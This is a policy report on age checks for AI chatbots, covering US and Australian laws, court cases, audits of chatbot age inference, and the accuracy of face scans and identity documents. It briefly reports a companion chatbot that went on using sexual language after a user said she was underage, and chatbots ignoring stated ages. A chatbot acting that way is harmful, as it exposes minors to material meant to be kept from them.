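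SB 1119 deletes the duties that SB 243 imposed when an operator knows that a user is a minor. The deletion has no delayed start date, so it presumably takes effect on 1 January 2027, as most California laws signed in 2026 do. The replacement protections start on 1 July 2027. Unless legislators fix this, California will have neither set of chatbot duties towards known minors for six months, though the suicide protocol for all users will remain. The argument over what "knows" means in SB 243 will then matter only for conduct before 2027.

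### Australia and Congress

Australia requires age checks based on the material a chatbot can produce. The eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, registered industry codes in September 2025 that cover AI companion chatbots, and the relevant parts took effect on 9 March 2026. They are separate from the minimum age of 16 for social media accounts. A provider whose chatbot can produce sexually explicit material, or material that encourages suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, must use age assurance to keep that material from children. Penalties reach A$49.5 million. Under a rule like this, an adult who wants help with a tax return has no reason to prove their age, so it burdens adults less than an age check before any use of the chatbot. It also leaves out much of what worries American legislators, such as flattery and emotional dependence.

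The GUARD Act, which Senator Josh Hawley introduced in October 2025, has gone further towards universal age checks than any other bill in the US Congress. It would ban minors from using AI companions and create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots solicit sexual conduct or self-harm from minors. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 30 April 2026.

Accounts differ on whether the committee's version would require general chatbots such as ChatGPT to verify users' ages. Medill (2026) reported that the bill would require all chatbots to do so. *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from the senator's office, describes a ban on AI companions for minors and a duty for chatbots generally to disclose that they are neither human nor professionals. The bill's formal title refers to age verification by "artificial intelligence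 chatbots" without limiting it to companions. If Medill's account is right, nobody in the United States could use a general chatbot without an age check.

The bill reached the Senate calendar on 11 May and had not received a floor vote by then (Bill Sponsor). Other proposals have competed with it. Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced the SAFE KIDS Act in June (Ripon Advance, *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis*, 2026). A Senate committee later advanced four child-safety measures, some covering chatbots, after the House had passed a rival package that several senators called "toothless" (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*). In late October, Levy still described Congress as doing little to regulate AI. Bills that have not passed both chambers when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

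| Law or bill | What happens if the provider has not established a user's age? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New York S9051B | It must withhold twelve listed features | Signed 28 October 2026; in force from 1 January 2027 |
| California SB 1119 | It must give the user a child's protections | Signed 10 September 2026; main duties from 1 July 2027 |
| Australian industry codes | It must withhold restricted material | In force since 9 March 2026 |
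| GUARD Act | It must withhold AI companions, or possibly the whole chatbot | Senate bill, not law |

### Who bears the uncertainty

Under COPPA's knowledge test, a general-audience service can treat a user of unknown age as an adult. If she is twelve, she goes without the law's protections. The New York and California laws reverse this presumption. An adult whose age is unknown loses features until she proves she is an adult, and the provider is liable if it guesses wrong without checking. A good argument for this approach is that the provider can build an age check and the adult can usually complete one, while a twelve-year-old can do very little if the company doesn't know her age.

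The reversal is only partial. Under New York's SAFE rules, an operator may presume that a user is an adult if every age-check method offered gives an inconclusive result and the operator does not otherwise know that the user is a minor. The rules also require an appeal process for people a check has misclassified.

New York's rule on flattery creates a further risk for providers that California has mostly avoided. California's SB 1119 requires only "reasonable measures" against praise that is excessive and disproportionate to the context, while New York's S9051B covers a design feature that generates flattery "at any point" in an interaction. Language models produce varied text, so no provider can promise that a chatbot will never tell a fifteen-year-old that her essay is wonderful. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million conversations with New York minors in a year and flatters in one of every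 thousand. At $25,000 for each of those 10,000 conversations, the maximum penalty would be $250 million. A court might well decide that a stray compliment is not a "design feature", and the attorney general is unlikely to pursue one. But a cautious company could still stop serving minors, or New Yorkers altogether, which the law does not require but does little to discourage. The Business Council predicted something like this when it said the bill would in effect ban minors from useful tools.

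### Protecting everyone by default

The alternative to checking everyone is to switch a feature off for everyone and check only the people who ask for it. EPIC (2025) recommended this to New York for social media feeds and night-time notifications because it reduces how much personal data companies collect. The reduction is smaller when more adults want the feature. If 5% of the invented chatbot's 96 million adult users want it to play a human character, 4.8 million people face a check, compared with 96 million under a rule that requires checks for everyone. If 60% want it to remember earlier conversations, 57.6 million face a check.

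Protecting everyone by default therefore makes sense for features that few adults use or that seriously harm minors, such as sexual role-play and simulated romance. Some defaults may also benefit adults, who are susceptible to sycophancy too. But limiting memory and session length for everyone on a general chatbot makes little sense, because so many adults depend on memory and long sessions for ordinary work.

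The average also doesn't show how unevenly the burden falls on adults. In New York, an adult who never talks to a chatbot about her feelings loses almost nothing. But a lonely widower who wants a companion with a human personality has to prove his age for a use he may not want to discuss with anyone. Someone with a chronic illness who declines the check will have to describe the illness again in every session.

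One of New York's defaults could also harm the minors it protects. Read literally, the rule on old information would bar a chatbot from using on Wednesday what a fifteen-year-old told it on Monday about having suicidal thoughts. SB 1119 avoids this problem by excluding information needed for a child's safety from its definition of persistent memory. New York's attorney general can write regulations, and this would be a sensible place to start.

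The principled objection is that government should not set the terms on which adults talk to a chatbot merely because children also use it. ITIF would rather legislators promoted parental controls, industry standards and safeguards aimed at documented harms. Parental controls burden adults much less, but, like ChatGPT's quiet hours, they work only if parents turn them on. Federal proposals that rely on parents have also drawn criticism. Mullin (2026), in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, objects on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that such a law overrides families' own choices.

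### What *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* decided

American courts once treated online age checks as a serious burden on adults' freedom of speech. The Supreme Court moved a long way from that position on 27 June 2025, when it upheld a Texas age-check law by six votes to three in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*. The law required commercial websites to verify visitors' ages if more than a third of their content was sexual material harmful to minors. The adult entertainment industry's trade association had challenged the law.

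Both sides accepted that a state may keep children from material that is obscene from a child's point of view. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, reasoned that this power includes the ordinary means of enforcing it, such as asking for proof of age. Adults have a right to see the material, he wrote, but no right to see it without showing their age. He concluded that the burden on adults is incidental and that the Texas law needs to pass only intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to advance an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. In dissent, Justice Elena Kagan argued that the law burdened adults' protected speech because of its content and should face strict scrutiny, which requires the state to show that no less restrictive law would work. She thought the law might survive even that test.

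The ruling helps a state that makes chatbot providers check ages before they supply pornography, but most of S9051B covers flattery, opinions and human characters, which are not obscene even for children. The majority's reasoning depends on the state's power to deny the speech to children. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors and refused to create a new category of speech that the state can keep from children. If chatbot flattery is speech, *Brown* is the closer precedent, and the state would have to meet strict scrutiny.

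New York's best reply is that it regulates how a product behaves, as a state might regulate a slot machine, and that a company's rights are weaker when no person chose the words. The Setzer case gives this argument some support, because the judge declined at an early stage to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. The state can also point out that, under S9051B, users can get answers on nearly every subject without an age check, including contraception and drug doses. The GUARD Act, on the broader account, would be much more vulnerable because it would require an age check for every subject.

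A case about app stores suggests how a challenge to age checks on chatbots might go. Texas passed a law requiring app stores to verify every user's age and get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app. In December 2025 Judge Robert Pitman, a federal trial judge, issued a preliminary order blocking it. He compared the law to making every bookshop check the age of every customer at the door, and found *Paxton* different because most apps have nothing to do with sexual material. A court could make the same comparison if a law required a general chatbot to check every user's age. Texas appealed to the Fifth Circuit, which had sided with the state on pornography sites before *Paxton* reached the Supreme Court.

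California's law is easier to defend than New York's in one respect, because a provider can comply without checking anyone's age. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the Ninth Circuit lifted the block on a privacy rule that offered a similar choice. But that rule concerned data, whereas a two-hour limit on adults' conversations itself burdens speech, if chatbot conversations count as speech. A provider could then argue that both options, checking ages and limiting everyone, are unconstitutional.

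Both statutes have severability clauses, which allow a court to strike down one part and leave the rest in force. If a court removed only New York's requirement to use a permitted method, the ban on the twelve features would still protect users the operator actually knows are minors. New York would then have a longer list of protections than COPPA, but the same weakness in deciding who receives them.

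## What can a chatbot infer about a user's age?

New York's rules allow age inference as one way to separate minors from adults, and providers have reason to like it because users don't have to do anything. The language model that writes a chatbot's replies can guess a user's age from the conversation, and a separate classifier can estimate it from the account's records. The two estimates can differ, and some of the most useful evidence from 2026 concerns cases where they did.

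### An audit of five chatbots

*Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026) reports an audit of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity. In December 2025 and January 2026, the researchers ran 1,050 automated chat sessions through the public websites, without logging in. They tested whether the chatbots could estimate a user's age from conversation alone, and whether anything happened when a chatbot identified a child under 13, the usual minimum age on all five services.

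The researchers wrote prompts as if from children aged 5, 7, 9 and 11, with spelling to match, giving each child five explicit prompts and six implicit ones. Explicit prompts stated an age, a birth date or a school grade. Implicit prompts only hinted at the child's age, for example with a sum about dimes and pennies or a question about a children's television programme. For comparison, they also wrote ten implicit prompts for a teenager and ten for an adult, on subjects such as Advanced Placement exams and salary negotiations.

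In an individual session, the script sent one prompt and asked, "How old do you think I am and why? Give me a number." It then asked for a short poem about dogs to see whether the chatbot would still answer. In a sequential session, the script sent all of a user's prompts in one chat, implicit ones first, and repeated the age question after each. An estimate counted as correct if it fell in the right age group: under 13, 13 to 17, or 18 and over.

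| User | Type of cue | Correct in individual sessions | Correct in sequential sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child aged 5 to 11 | Explicit | 93% | 99% |
| Child aged 5 to 11 | Implicit | 19% | 30% on average; 42% after the last implicit prompt |
| Teenager | Implicit | 78% | 87% |
| Adult | Implicit | 79% | 99% |

The explicit results involve little inference, since the user has just disclosed her age or grade. The implicit results show that evidence of age accumulates, but mainly for the youngest users. After six hints, the chatbots placed the 5-year-old under 13 in 67% of sessions and the 11-year-old in 7% (one session out of 15).

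In 720 sessions with a scripted child user, no chatbot ended the chat or blocked the user. Two replies suggested having a trusted adult nearby or to talk to, but neither mentioned parental consent.

ChatGPT accepted a birth date in July 2020 and put the user's age at 5, then changed its answer to 16 in the next exchange. Meta AI used childish language early in its chats with children, but it estimated that the 5-year-old was over 20 until she disclosed her real age. The researchers call this pattern "willful ignorance".

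The data don't fully support that interpretation. The researchers counted a refusal to guess as a wrong answer, and the chatbots willingly offered an estimate after only 46% of the implicit child prompts, so the 19% reflects both failures to infer an age and refusals to state one. A model that assumes most users are adults will also be right about adults without inferring anything, and wrong about children until it has seen enough hints. It can also copy a user's spelling and emojis without estimating an age. Whether a company "knows" what its chatbot has guessed depends on the actual-knowledge standard.

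The audit has other limits. The researchers wrote the prompts themselves because they knew of no collection of real conversations between children and chatbots. A real nine-year-old might reveal less about their age within six messages, though six months of use could reveal far more. All the explicit prompts were written in the voice of children under 13, so the audit provides little evidence on whether chatbots can tell a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old, as the newer chatbot laws require. Nobody logged in, so the audit could not test systems that judge accounts by their history. A block in a logged-out session would also last only until the child opened a new window.

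The researchers did show that a chatbot can act on what it infers. They gave Google's Gemini 3 model no special training, only written instructions to keep a running estimate of the user's age, and to end the chat and send the user to a parent once it was confident that the user was under 13. It did so in 59 of 60 sessions with a single explicit cue, but in only 6 of 72 sessions with a single implicit cue, all of them with the 5-year-old.

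### Predicting age from text

Inferring whether a user is a minor is harder when a law protects everyone under 18. *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests this problem with 8,328 Chinese conversations built for the study, about half of them requests for emotional support and half requests for help with studying. Many of the adults were deliberately difficult cases, such as university students or people preparing for professional exams. Nobody stated an age in the 1,665 test conversations, and half of the speakers were minors.

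When the researchers simply asked Google's gemini-2.5-flash-lite, a small and inexpensive model, to classify the speaker, it identified 88% of the minors. Of the speakers it labelled minors, 83% were minors. The researchers then used a stricter procedure that required the model to quote the words supporting its conclusion and check whose life those words described. This check matters because a mother who asks about her daughter's algebra homework uses the same vocabulary as the daughter. With this procedure, the model identified 90% of the minors, and 94% of the speakers it labelled minors were minors.

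People found the task difficult too. Fifty adults in their twenties read 40 of the conversations, selected to include many hard ones, and judged 72.6% correctly. On the borderline conversations their accuracy was 54.8%, little better than chance, though there were only five of these.

The conversations were synthetic, and Zhang and colleagues do not claim that their results would carry over to a real platform. They also advise against taking high-stakes automatic action based on such a prediction alone. Their system treats a speaker as an adult when the evidence is insufficient, so it misclassifies fewer adults but misses more minors. A provider with a duty to protect minors may well want the opposite tradeoff.

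### How OpenAI estimates age

In *Building towards age prediction* (2025), OpenAI promised to put teenagers' safety ahead of privacy and freedom when these principles conflict. It began rolling out its age-prediction system on ChatGPT's consumer plans on 20 January 2026. OpenAI said the system uses the age of the account, the times of day when someone is active, patterns of use over time and the user's stated age. OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics a user talks about.

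Any single signal, such as the time of day, is weak evidence of age, since a night-shift nurse and a fifteen-year-old on holiday may both be typing at two in the morning. A classifier combines many such signals into an estimate, and OpenAI says it defaults to its teenage settings when that estimate is uncertain.

ChatGPT's age prediction can override the birth date a user gave at registration, and it can change. OpenAI may move an account it has treated as an adult's for months into ChatGPT for Teens. The user then receives an email and a prompt to verify her age, and can keep using the service with the teen restrictions in the meantime.

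An adult can appeal by following a link in the account settings to Persona, an identity-verification company. In January OpenAI described the check as a selfie. By November, Persona could ask for a live selfie, a government identity document or both, depending on the country. OpenAI says Persona deletes the images within seven days and passes on only a date of birth or an age prediction. Once Persona has verified a user, OpenAI stops running age prediction on the account.

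A teenager whom the system mistakes for an adult has no reason to appeal. If an account moves to the adult version by mistake, OpenAI advises parents to talk to their child about verifying her age, because only the child can complete the check. Few sixteen-year-olds will submit a photo of their face if doing so means losing features. OpenAI will therefore hear from many misclassified adults and hardly any misclassified minors. If it adjusts the system based on these complaints, it will tend to miss more minors.

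### How often it fails

The only public error rate for OpenAI's age-prediction system comes from a leak. In March 2026, The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* cited a Wall Street Journal report that the system had at times mistaken about 12% of minors for adults. At that rate, it would misclassify about 12 million of the 100 million minors reported to use ChatGPT each week. Earlier that month, OpenAI had indefinitely postponed an "adult mode" with erotic content. It said it wanted to work on other products first, and that internal concerns and technical challenges had also played a part.

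The leak did not include a figure for the opposite error, adults being classified as teens. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that adults were landing in teen mode after the rollout, but complaints don't show how often this happens. When ChatGPT for Teens launched in August, Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media pointed out in Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* that OpenAI had published neither error rate.

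Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes an outside test of whether ChatGPT would move accounts to its teenage version when the chats suggested a young user. Over seven days, testers used several accounts registered to 19-year-olds to send about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats, both during and after school hours. They wrote about starting puberty, locker combinations, summer camp and middle-school homework, but none of the accounts moved to the teenage version. The testers then wrote that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this in its replies, once remarking on how much people's growth varies at that age, but the accounts stayed in the adult version.

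The test covered only a handful of accounts for one week, so it cannot show how many minors the system misses, and it doesn't contradict the leaked 12%. Account age is one of the signals, so new accounts are probably among the hardest to judge. The test shows that a teenager who lies about her birth date can spend at least a week without the teenage protections. It also suggests that OpenAI's default to the teenage settings doesn't cover new accounts with an adult birth date, since the test accounts would otherwise have started with those settings.

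The failure to act on "I am 13" is the hardest to excuse. When a user states their age repeatedly, OpenAI has good reason to ask them to verify it. OpenAI could reasonably decide that a single statement is not enough to reclassify an account, since the user may be a novelist writing in a child's voice or a father typing for his son. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) recommends that OpenAI either identify teenagers much faster or check ages before giving access. Fowler writes on behalf of the institute that ran the test, so this is the institute's recommendation, not a second finding.

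### Character.AI, Google and Meta

Character.AI attaches a heavier consequence to its age estimates. In October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November and introduce age assurance to identify them (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). Its model considers which characters a user chooses, other data from the site and from third parties (The Verge, *Character.AI is banning minors from AI character chats*), and login information (PiunikaWeb, 2025). The choice of character may be a stronger clue to age than anything a general chatbot has, because talking mostly to cartoon heroes reveals more than asking about fractions. Adults misclassified as minors can verify their age through Persona, as at OpenAI.

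It is doubtful how well this works. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people's use of Character.AI, describes the platform's age limits as weakly enforced and easy to evade by signing up with a false age. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), which examines teenagers' reliance on companion chatbots, quotes a user who said a bot continued to use sexual language after she told it she was underage. This single account doesn't show how often that happens, but it matches what the testers saw on ChatGPT, where stating an age made no meaningful difference.

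Google can estimate a user's age from years of activity in its other products. Tech Policy Press reports that Google's American model considers search history, YouTube viewing and the age of the account, and that Google applies stricter protections to likely minors. Google can easily infer that a person who has had the same account for twenty years is almost certainly an adult, but a young company like Character.AI has no accounts that old.

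Meta built its system for social media, where users leave different clues. Fortune (2026) lists posts about birthdays or school, friends, likes and login times; someone who is never online during school hours is probably at school. Meta also scans photographs and videos for cues such as height and bone structure, but says this is not facial recognition. According to Meta's *New AI-Powered Age Assurance Measures to Place Teens in Age-Appropriate Experiences*, the company deactivates an account that appears to be underage, and the owner must prove her age to prevent its deletion. A user who contests an estimate can verify her age through the company Yoti, according to Biometric Update.

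Meta launched these checks without accuracy data, according to eWeek's *Meta Launches AI Age Checks for Teens Without Accuracy Data*. But under a legal settlement that PBS describes, the company agreed to regular outside audits and specific goals for how often it mistakes minors for adults. OpenAI, Google and Character.AI do not appear to have publicly made comparable commitments.

### Missed minors and misclassified adults

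A hypothetical model correctly flags 90% of minors and wrongly flags 5% of adults. If it is applied to a chatbot's 1,000,000 users, the proportion of flagged users who are minors depends heavily on how many minors use the chatbot.

| Invented example | 10% of users are minors | 2% of users are minors |
|---|---|---|
| Minors | 100,000 | 20,000 |
| Minors flagged | 90,000 | 18,000 |
| Missed minors | 10,000 | 2,000 |
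| Misclassified adults | 45,000 | 49,000 |
| Adults as a share of everyone flagged | 33% | 73% |

If p is the minors' share of users, c the share of minors the system catches and w the share of adults it wrongly flags, then adults make up this share of everyone flagged:

(1 − p) × w ÷ (p × c + (1 − p) × w)

The classifier has the same error rates in both columns, but the second column has more adults to misclassify and fewer minors to identify correctly. Laboratory results can mislead for the same reason. In the Chinese study, 94% of the speakers flagged as minors were minors, but half of all the speakers tested were minors. The published figures imply that the system wrongly flagged about 6% of adults. At the same error rates, 62% of flagged users would be minors on a service where minors are 10% of users, and 23% would be on a service where they are 2%.

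A provider can move the threshold. Suppose a stricter setting in the first column catches 97% of minors but flags 15% of adults. It would protect another 7,000 minors and restrict another 90,000 adults, or about 13 for each extra minor. Whether that is worth it depends on what happens to the people it flags. If flagged adults get teenage settings that they can lift with a selfie, inconveniencing 13 of them may be justified to protect one fourteen-year-old from sexual role-play. Deleting 13 adults' accounts to remove one child's would be much harder to defend.

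### Why 17 and 18 look alike

The results averaged above differ widely by age. Classifiers pick up signs of a person's stage of life, such as homework, a school timetable or a mention of a landlord, and these don't change when someone turns 18. Two classmates in the last year of high school may ask the same questions at the same hours, even though only one is legally an adult.

Suppose a system's age estimates follow a bell curve around the true age with a standard deviation of two years, again an invented figure, and it treats anyone it estimates at 18 or over as an adult. It would mistake about 0.1% of 12-year-olds, 7% of 15-year-olds and 31% of users who have just turned 17 for adults. The share rises with age because a smaller overestimate is enough to reach 18. The system would also mistake 31% of users who have just turned 19 for minors.

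The same thing happened in the audit at the COPPA boundary, where the chatbots identified the 5-year-old as under 13 much more reliably than the 11-year-old. Even the researchers' own age-gating chatbot once showed uncertainty about whether a sixth-grader might already be 13. New York's rules account for this difficulty by allowing a far higher miss rate for 17-year-olds than for younger children.

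Mistaking a 17-year-old for an adult is probably less harmful than mistaking a 13-year-old for one, since the 17-year-old will have adult access within a year anyway. So the overall share of minors a system mistakes for adults is a poor measure of safety. If two systems each miss 10% of minors, the one that misses almost only 17-year-olds is much better than the one that misses 10% at every age.

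### What a provider should publish

Overall accuracy is the least useful figure. In the invented example with 2% minors, the system classifies 94.9% of users correctly, but one that flagged nobody as a minor would classify 98% correctly. The share of users in the adult version who are adults is nearly as uninformative. It would be almost 99% in the first column, even though 10,000 minors go unprotected.

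A provider should instead report:

- the share of minors it misses at each age, and the share of adults it wrongly flags, with separate figures for those aged 18 to 25
- the miss rate among minors who gave a false adult birth date
- how many days or conversations it usually needs before it flags a minor
- what the system does when a user states her age in a chat
- how many people it flags, how many appeal, and how many of the appeals succeed
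- how it treats logged-out visitors, shared accounts and users it is unsure about

The figure for false birth dates matters because a provider could otherwise credit its inference with detecting minors who gave their real age. Suppose that 70,000 of the 100,000 minors in the first column gave their real age and the system caught 20,000 of the other 30,000. The provider could advertise a 90% detection rate while missing a third of the minors it needed inference to find. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, Torney and Radesky ask OpenAI how well it detects teenagers who are logged out or gave a false age.

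The provider also has to say how it learned users' true ages. People who appeal are a biased sample, since nearly all of them are adults. A better method is to invite a random sample of users to confirm their ages another way, perhaps for payment, though minors who lied at registration may be the least willing to take part. An outside auditor could supplement this with test accounts, run for months rather than a week. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* recommends that providers give researchers access to their age-gating systems through a programming interface, which would make such tests much cheaper.

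Publishing the miss rate for 15-year-olds would not show them how to evade the system, though companies may object that publication would teach teenagers to do so. That concern is a fair reason to keep the exact signals and their weights private. Published error rates also need clear definitions. PBS uses "false positive" for a minor whom Meta identifies as over 18, while an engineer whose system looks for minors would call the same mistake a false negative. If a company published a "false positive rate" of 5% without defining it, the figure could mean that the system treats one in twenty minors as adults or one in twenty adults as minors.

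## How accurate are face scans, identity documents and device signals?

Adults whom ChatGPT's age prediction mistakes for teenagers can verify their age with a face scan or identity document, and New York will let operators use these methods from the start. Researchers have measured the accuracy of face scans in far more detail than that of documents or device signals. The reliability of a document or device signal depends largely on who is holding the document or who typed in the age, and laboratory tests provide little information about either.

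### How a face scan produces an age

Developers train a facial age estimation model on photographs labelled with people's ages. Given a new photograph, the model returns an estimated age, such as 19.4. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024), the running record of tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that face recognition compares two photographs to decide whether they show the same person, but age estimation needs only one. The operator can delete that photograph straight away.

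The standard measure is mean absolute error, the average gap in years between estimated and true age. It is a poor guide to accuracy at a legal age limit. Suppose one system estimates three 17-year-olds as 16, 17 and 23, and another estimates them as 15, 15 and 14. Both have a mean absolute error of 2.3 years, but only the first lets a minor through as an adult. *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems* (2026) gives an example from real data, a system with a mean absolute error of 2.94 years that wrongly rejected 21.4% of eligible people at an age limit of 60.

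Estimates also vary for reasons other than age. NIST bought 1,991 photographs from the artist Noah Kalina, who has taken a self-portrait every day since 2000. The first six algorithms it tested nearly always overestimated his age, typically by about five years, and their estimates fluctuated from day to day. In a one-minute video of a researcher, the estimates changed when he talked, smiled or frowned.

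Because of these errors, operators often set a "challenge age" above the legal limit, commonly 25 for a limit of 18. Anyone estimated to be 25 or over passes, and everyone else must prove their age another way. A minor who passes is a missed minor, which NIST calls a "false positive."

### NIST's results for teenagers

NIST's evaluation is free and open to any developer. By August 2025, NIST had tested 33 algorithms from 20 developers on more than 11 million photographs from US government files. The results by age below show the share of each age group that an algorithm judged to be 25 or older. They come from photographs that immigration offices took of applicants aged 14 and over, in good light and against a plain background.

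| Algorithm | Age 14 | Age 15 | Age 16 | Age 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia, June 2025 (lowest at 17) | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.8% | 1.9% |
| Yoti, July 2025 | 1.0% | 1.7% | 3.9% | 6.7% |
| Ondato, March 2025 (median at 17) | 1.5% | 2.9% | 4.7% | 7.8% |
| Hangzhuo AIlu, March 2025 (highest at 17) | 24.6% | 33.6% | 44.4% | 52.2% |

The choice of supplier matters, since the worst algorithm missed 27 times as many 17-year-olds as the best. New York's rules will allow a miss rate of up to 15% at age 17, and 26 of the 33 algorithms stayed below that with a challenge age of 25.

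Algorithms have since improved. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that in NIST's update of 15 May 2026, an algorithm from Dermalog had the lowest false positive rate, 1.7% (plus or minus one percentage point), at a challenge age of 25. The article doesn't specify the ages or photographs used to calculate that rate, so the rate isn't directly comparable with the table.

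Age limits below 18 are harder to enforce with face scans. According to Biometric Update's *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans*, an algorithm from Yoti had the lowest weighted average error, 1.88 years, on NIST's separate child online safety measure for ages 13 to 16 when NIST updated its results on 7 October 2024. But it correctly accepted only 57% of that age group and wrongly accepted 8.3% of children aged 8 to 12. A service with a minimum age of 13 could set a challenge age of 16 or 17 as a buffer, but that would send most of its younger teenagers to a second check, and few of them have an identity document to show.

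### What a buffer costs

Suppose a chatbot has a million users, of whom 100,000 are minors, spread evenly over the ages 14 to 17. The provider scans everyone's face with the Yoti algorithm in the table, and can set the challenge age at 25 or 28. NIST's rates give these results:

| Invented example | Challenge age 25 | Challenge age 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Missed minors aged 14 | 250 | 50 |
| Missed minors aged 15 | 425 | 125 |
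| Missed minors aged 16 | 975 | 275 |
| Missed minors aged 17 | 1,675 | 475 |
| All missed minors | 3,325 | 925 |
| Adults who fail the scan | 82,800 | 136,800 |

Raising the challenge age protects another 2,400 minors and stops another 54,000 adults, or about 22 adults for each minor. Half the minors who still pass the check are 17.

The adults who fail are mostly young. At a challenge age of 25, the algorithm stopped 91% of 18-year-olds and 76% of 20-year-olds. NIST's overall rate for adults is based on equal numbers at every age from 18 to 71, so a chatbot whose users are mostly in their twenties would stop a far larger share of adults than the table shows. Adults who are stopped end up misclassified only if the provider offers no second check or they have no way to pass it. A face scan with a buffer is therefore an easy way to clear people over 30, but it clears few 19-year-olds.

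### Sex, region of birth and skin tone

Error rates vary widely by sex and region of birth. With the same Yoti algorithm and a challenge age of 25, the share of 17-year-old girls judged to be 25 or older was 12% for those born in East Asia, 11% for East Africa and 5% for Eastern Europe. For boys the figures were 2.0%, 1.2% and 0.6%. Most algorithms, but not all, overestimate girls' ages more often than boys'. An older Neurotechnology algorithm passed 76% of boys born in East Africa and 39% of girls. The regional pattern also varies, and a Dermalog algorithm did worst with girls born in Eastern Europe, passing 31%. The figures for individual groups have margins of error of several percentage points.

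*FATE* (Hanaoka, 2025), a presentation of the same evaluation, reports that error among people aged 14 to 30 was lowest for Eastern European men, at 1.8 years, and highest for East African women, at 3.3 years. A provider that sets its buffer by the average miss rate will therefore protect some girls much less well than it thinks. Face scans probably stop adult men wrongly more often than adult women. In the May 2026 update, an algorithm from Onfido wrongly stopped 12.8% of adult men and 6.0% of adult women, as one would expect if it overestimated women's ages more.

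NIST reports these figures by region of birth, a rough substitute for ethnicity, rather than by skin tone. It deliberately doesn't try to infer skin tone from photographs, partly because algorithms also respond to features such as the jaw and cheekbones. The regions include West Africa and South Asia but not Western Europe or the Americas, so the results don't describe a typical American or British user base.

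### Australia's trial

Australia's government commissioned the Age Assurance Technology Trial before its minimum age of 16 for social media accounts took effect. The Australian Government's *Albanese Government releases Age Assurance Technology Trial findings* reports that the trial examined more than 60 technologies from 48 vendors, including document checks, age inference, and estimation from faces and hand movements. NIST tests algorithms on stored photographs, whereas the trial also looked at products in use. The trial's *Part A* covers field trials in schools and assessments of how ready each technology was for use.

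The government's announcement of the trial's conclusions called age assurance "practical and achievable" and said no single method suits every service. The trial's summary of *Part D*, the volume on age estimation, describes estimation as quick, document-free and well suited to deciding whether someone is above or below an age threshold. Results were weaker for the youngest users, and Biometric Update's *Age assurance tech trial highlights providers for verification, estimation* notes that the final report acknowledged problems at the threshold of 13. The article also says the organisers presented the work as a study of what was possible, not a recommendation of particular products.

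Critics have attacked the trial for blurring the difference between finding that a technology can work and measuring how many minors a given service will miss. The first is a much weaker result. The Free Speech Union of Australia, a campaign group, objects that the 1,200-page report had a single peer reviewer, chosen by the trial team, and that some people involved resigned in protest. The Guardian analysed the trial's data and disputed the trial's statement on demographic bias, according to Biometric Update's *Age assurance trials statement on bias called into question in data analysis*. Tony Allen, speaking for the trial, welcomed the analysis and said the team had published the data to encourage such work. Having only one reviewer, chosen by the trial team, is a weakness, but the published data partly make up for it because outsiders can check the claims.

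*Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) is more cautious and rates the assurance that age estimation provides as low to medium. Estimates tend to be least accurate for teenagers and young adults, whose ages matter most legally. In the worst cases it describes, a scan could place a typical 17-year-old at 13 or 14, or at over 20.

### Identity documents

A passport or driving licence gives a birth date, so it can distinguish a user who turned 18 yesterday from one who turns 18 tomorrow, which no face scan or behavioural model can do. A document check proves someone's age only if the document is genuine, belongs to the person presenting it, and shows the correct birth date.

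Ownership is the hardest of these to establish online. A shop assistant can compare a licence with the customer's face, but a picture of one shows a website only that the user has access to an adult's licence, which could belong to an older sister. A stricter check uses face recognition to compare a live selfie with the photograph on the document, so the user must hand over both images. Even then, the company must detect whether a living person is in front of the camera. A credit card is weaker evidence than a licence because it shows only that somebody in the household qualified for one.

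Official birth dates are usually right, but not always. *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems* points out that ID records may contain false ages, and that a model trained on those records learns to match them. Its reported accuracy therefore measures agreement with the records, not with people's true ages. This matters little for a chatbot in a country with reliable birth registration, but a provider with users worldwide can't assume that records are equally reliable everywhere.

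Many people also have no suitable document, including adults who neither drive nor travel abroad, recent migrants, and people whose licences have lapsed. Younger users are the least likely to have one. A law with an age limit of 18 can treat people without documents as minors, which is wrong for some adults but still protects children. Documents are much less useful when the limit is 13 or 16, because a 16-year-old may have no proof of age except a passport. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* describes face scans as more inclusive than document checks for this reason.

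Few error rates are public for complete document checks, and NIST's age evaluation doesn't cover them. Documents are more accurate for the birth date itself, but it is much less certain that the whole checking procedure is more accurate.

### Device and app-store signals

An age signal can't be more accurate than the age entered, and California's AB 1043 doesn't require anyone to check that age. Hanaoka and colleagues list "high integrity age data from a trusted device" as a possible method of age assurance, but this method depends on the data being accurate. Utah's law comes closer to ensuring accuracy because it requires app stores to verify ages.

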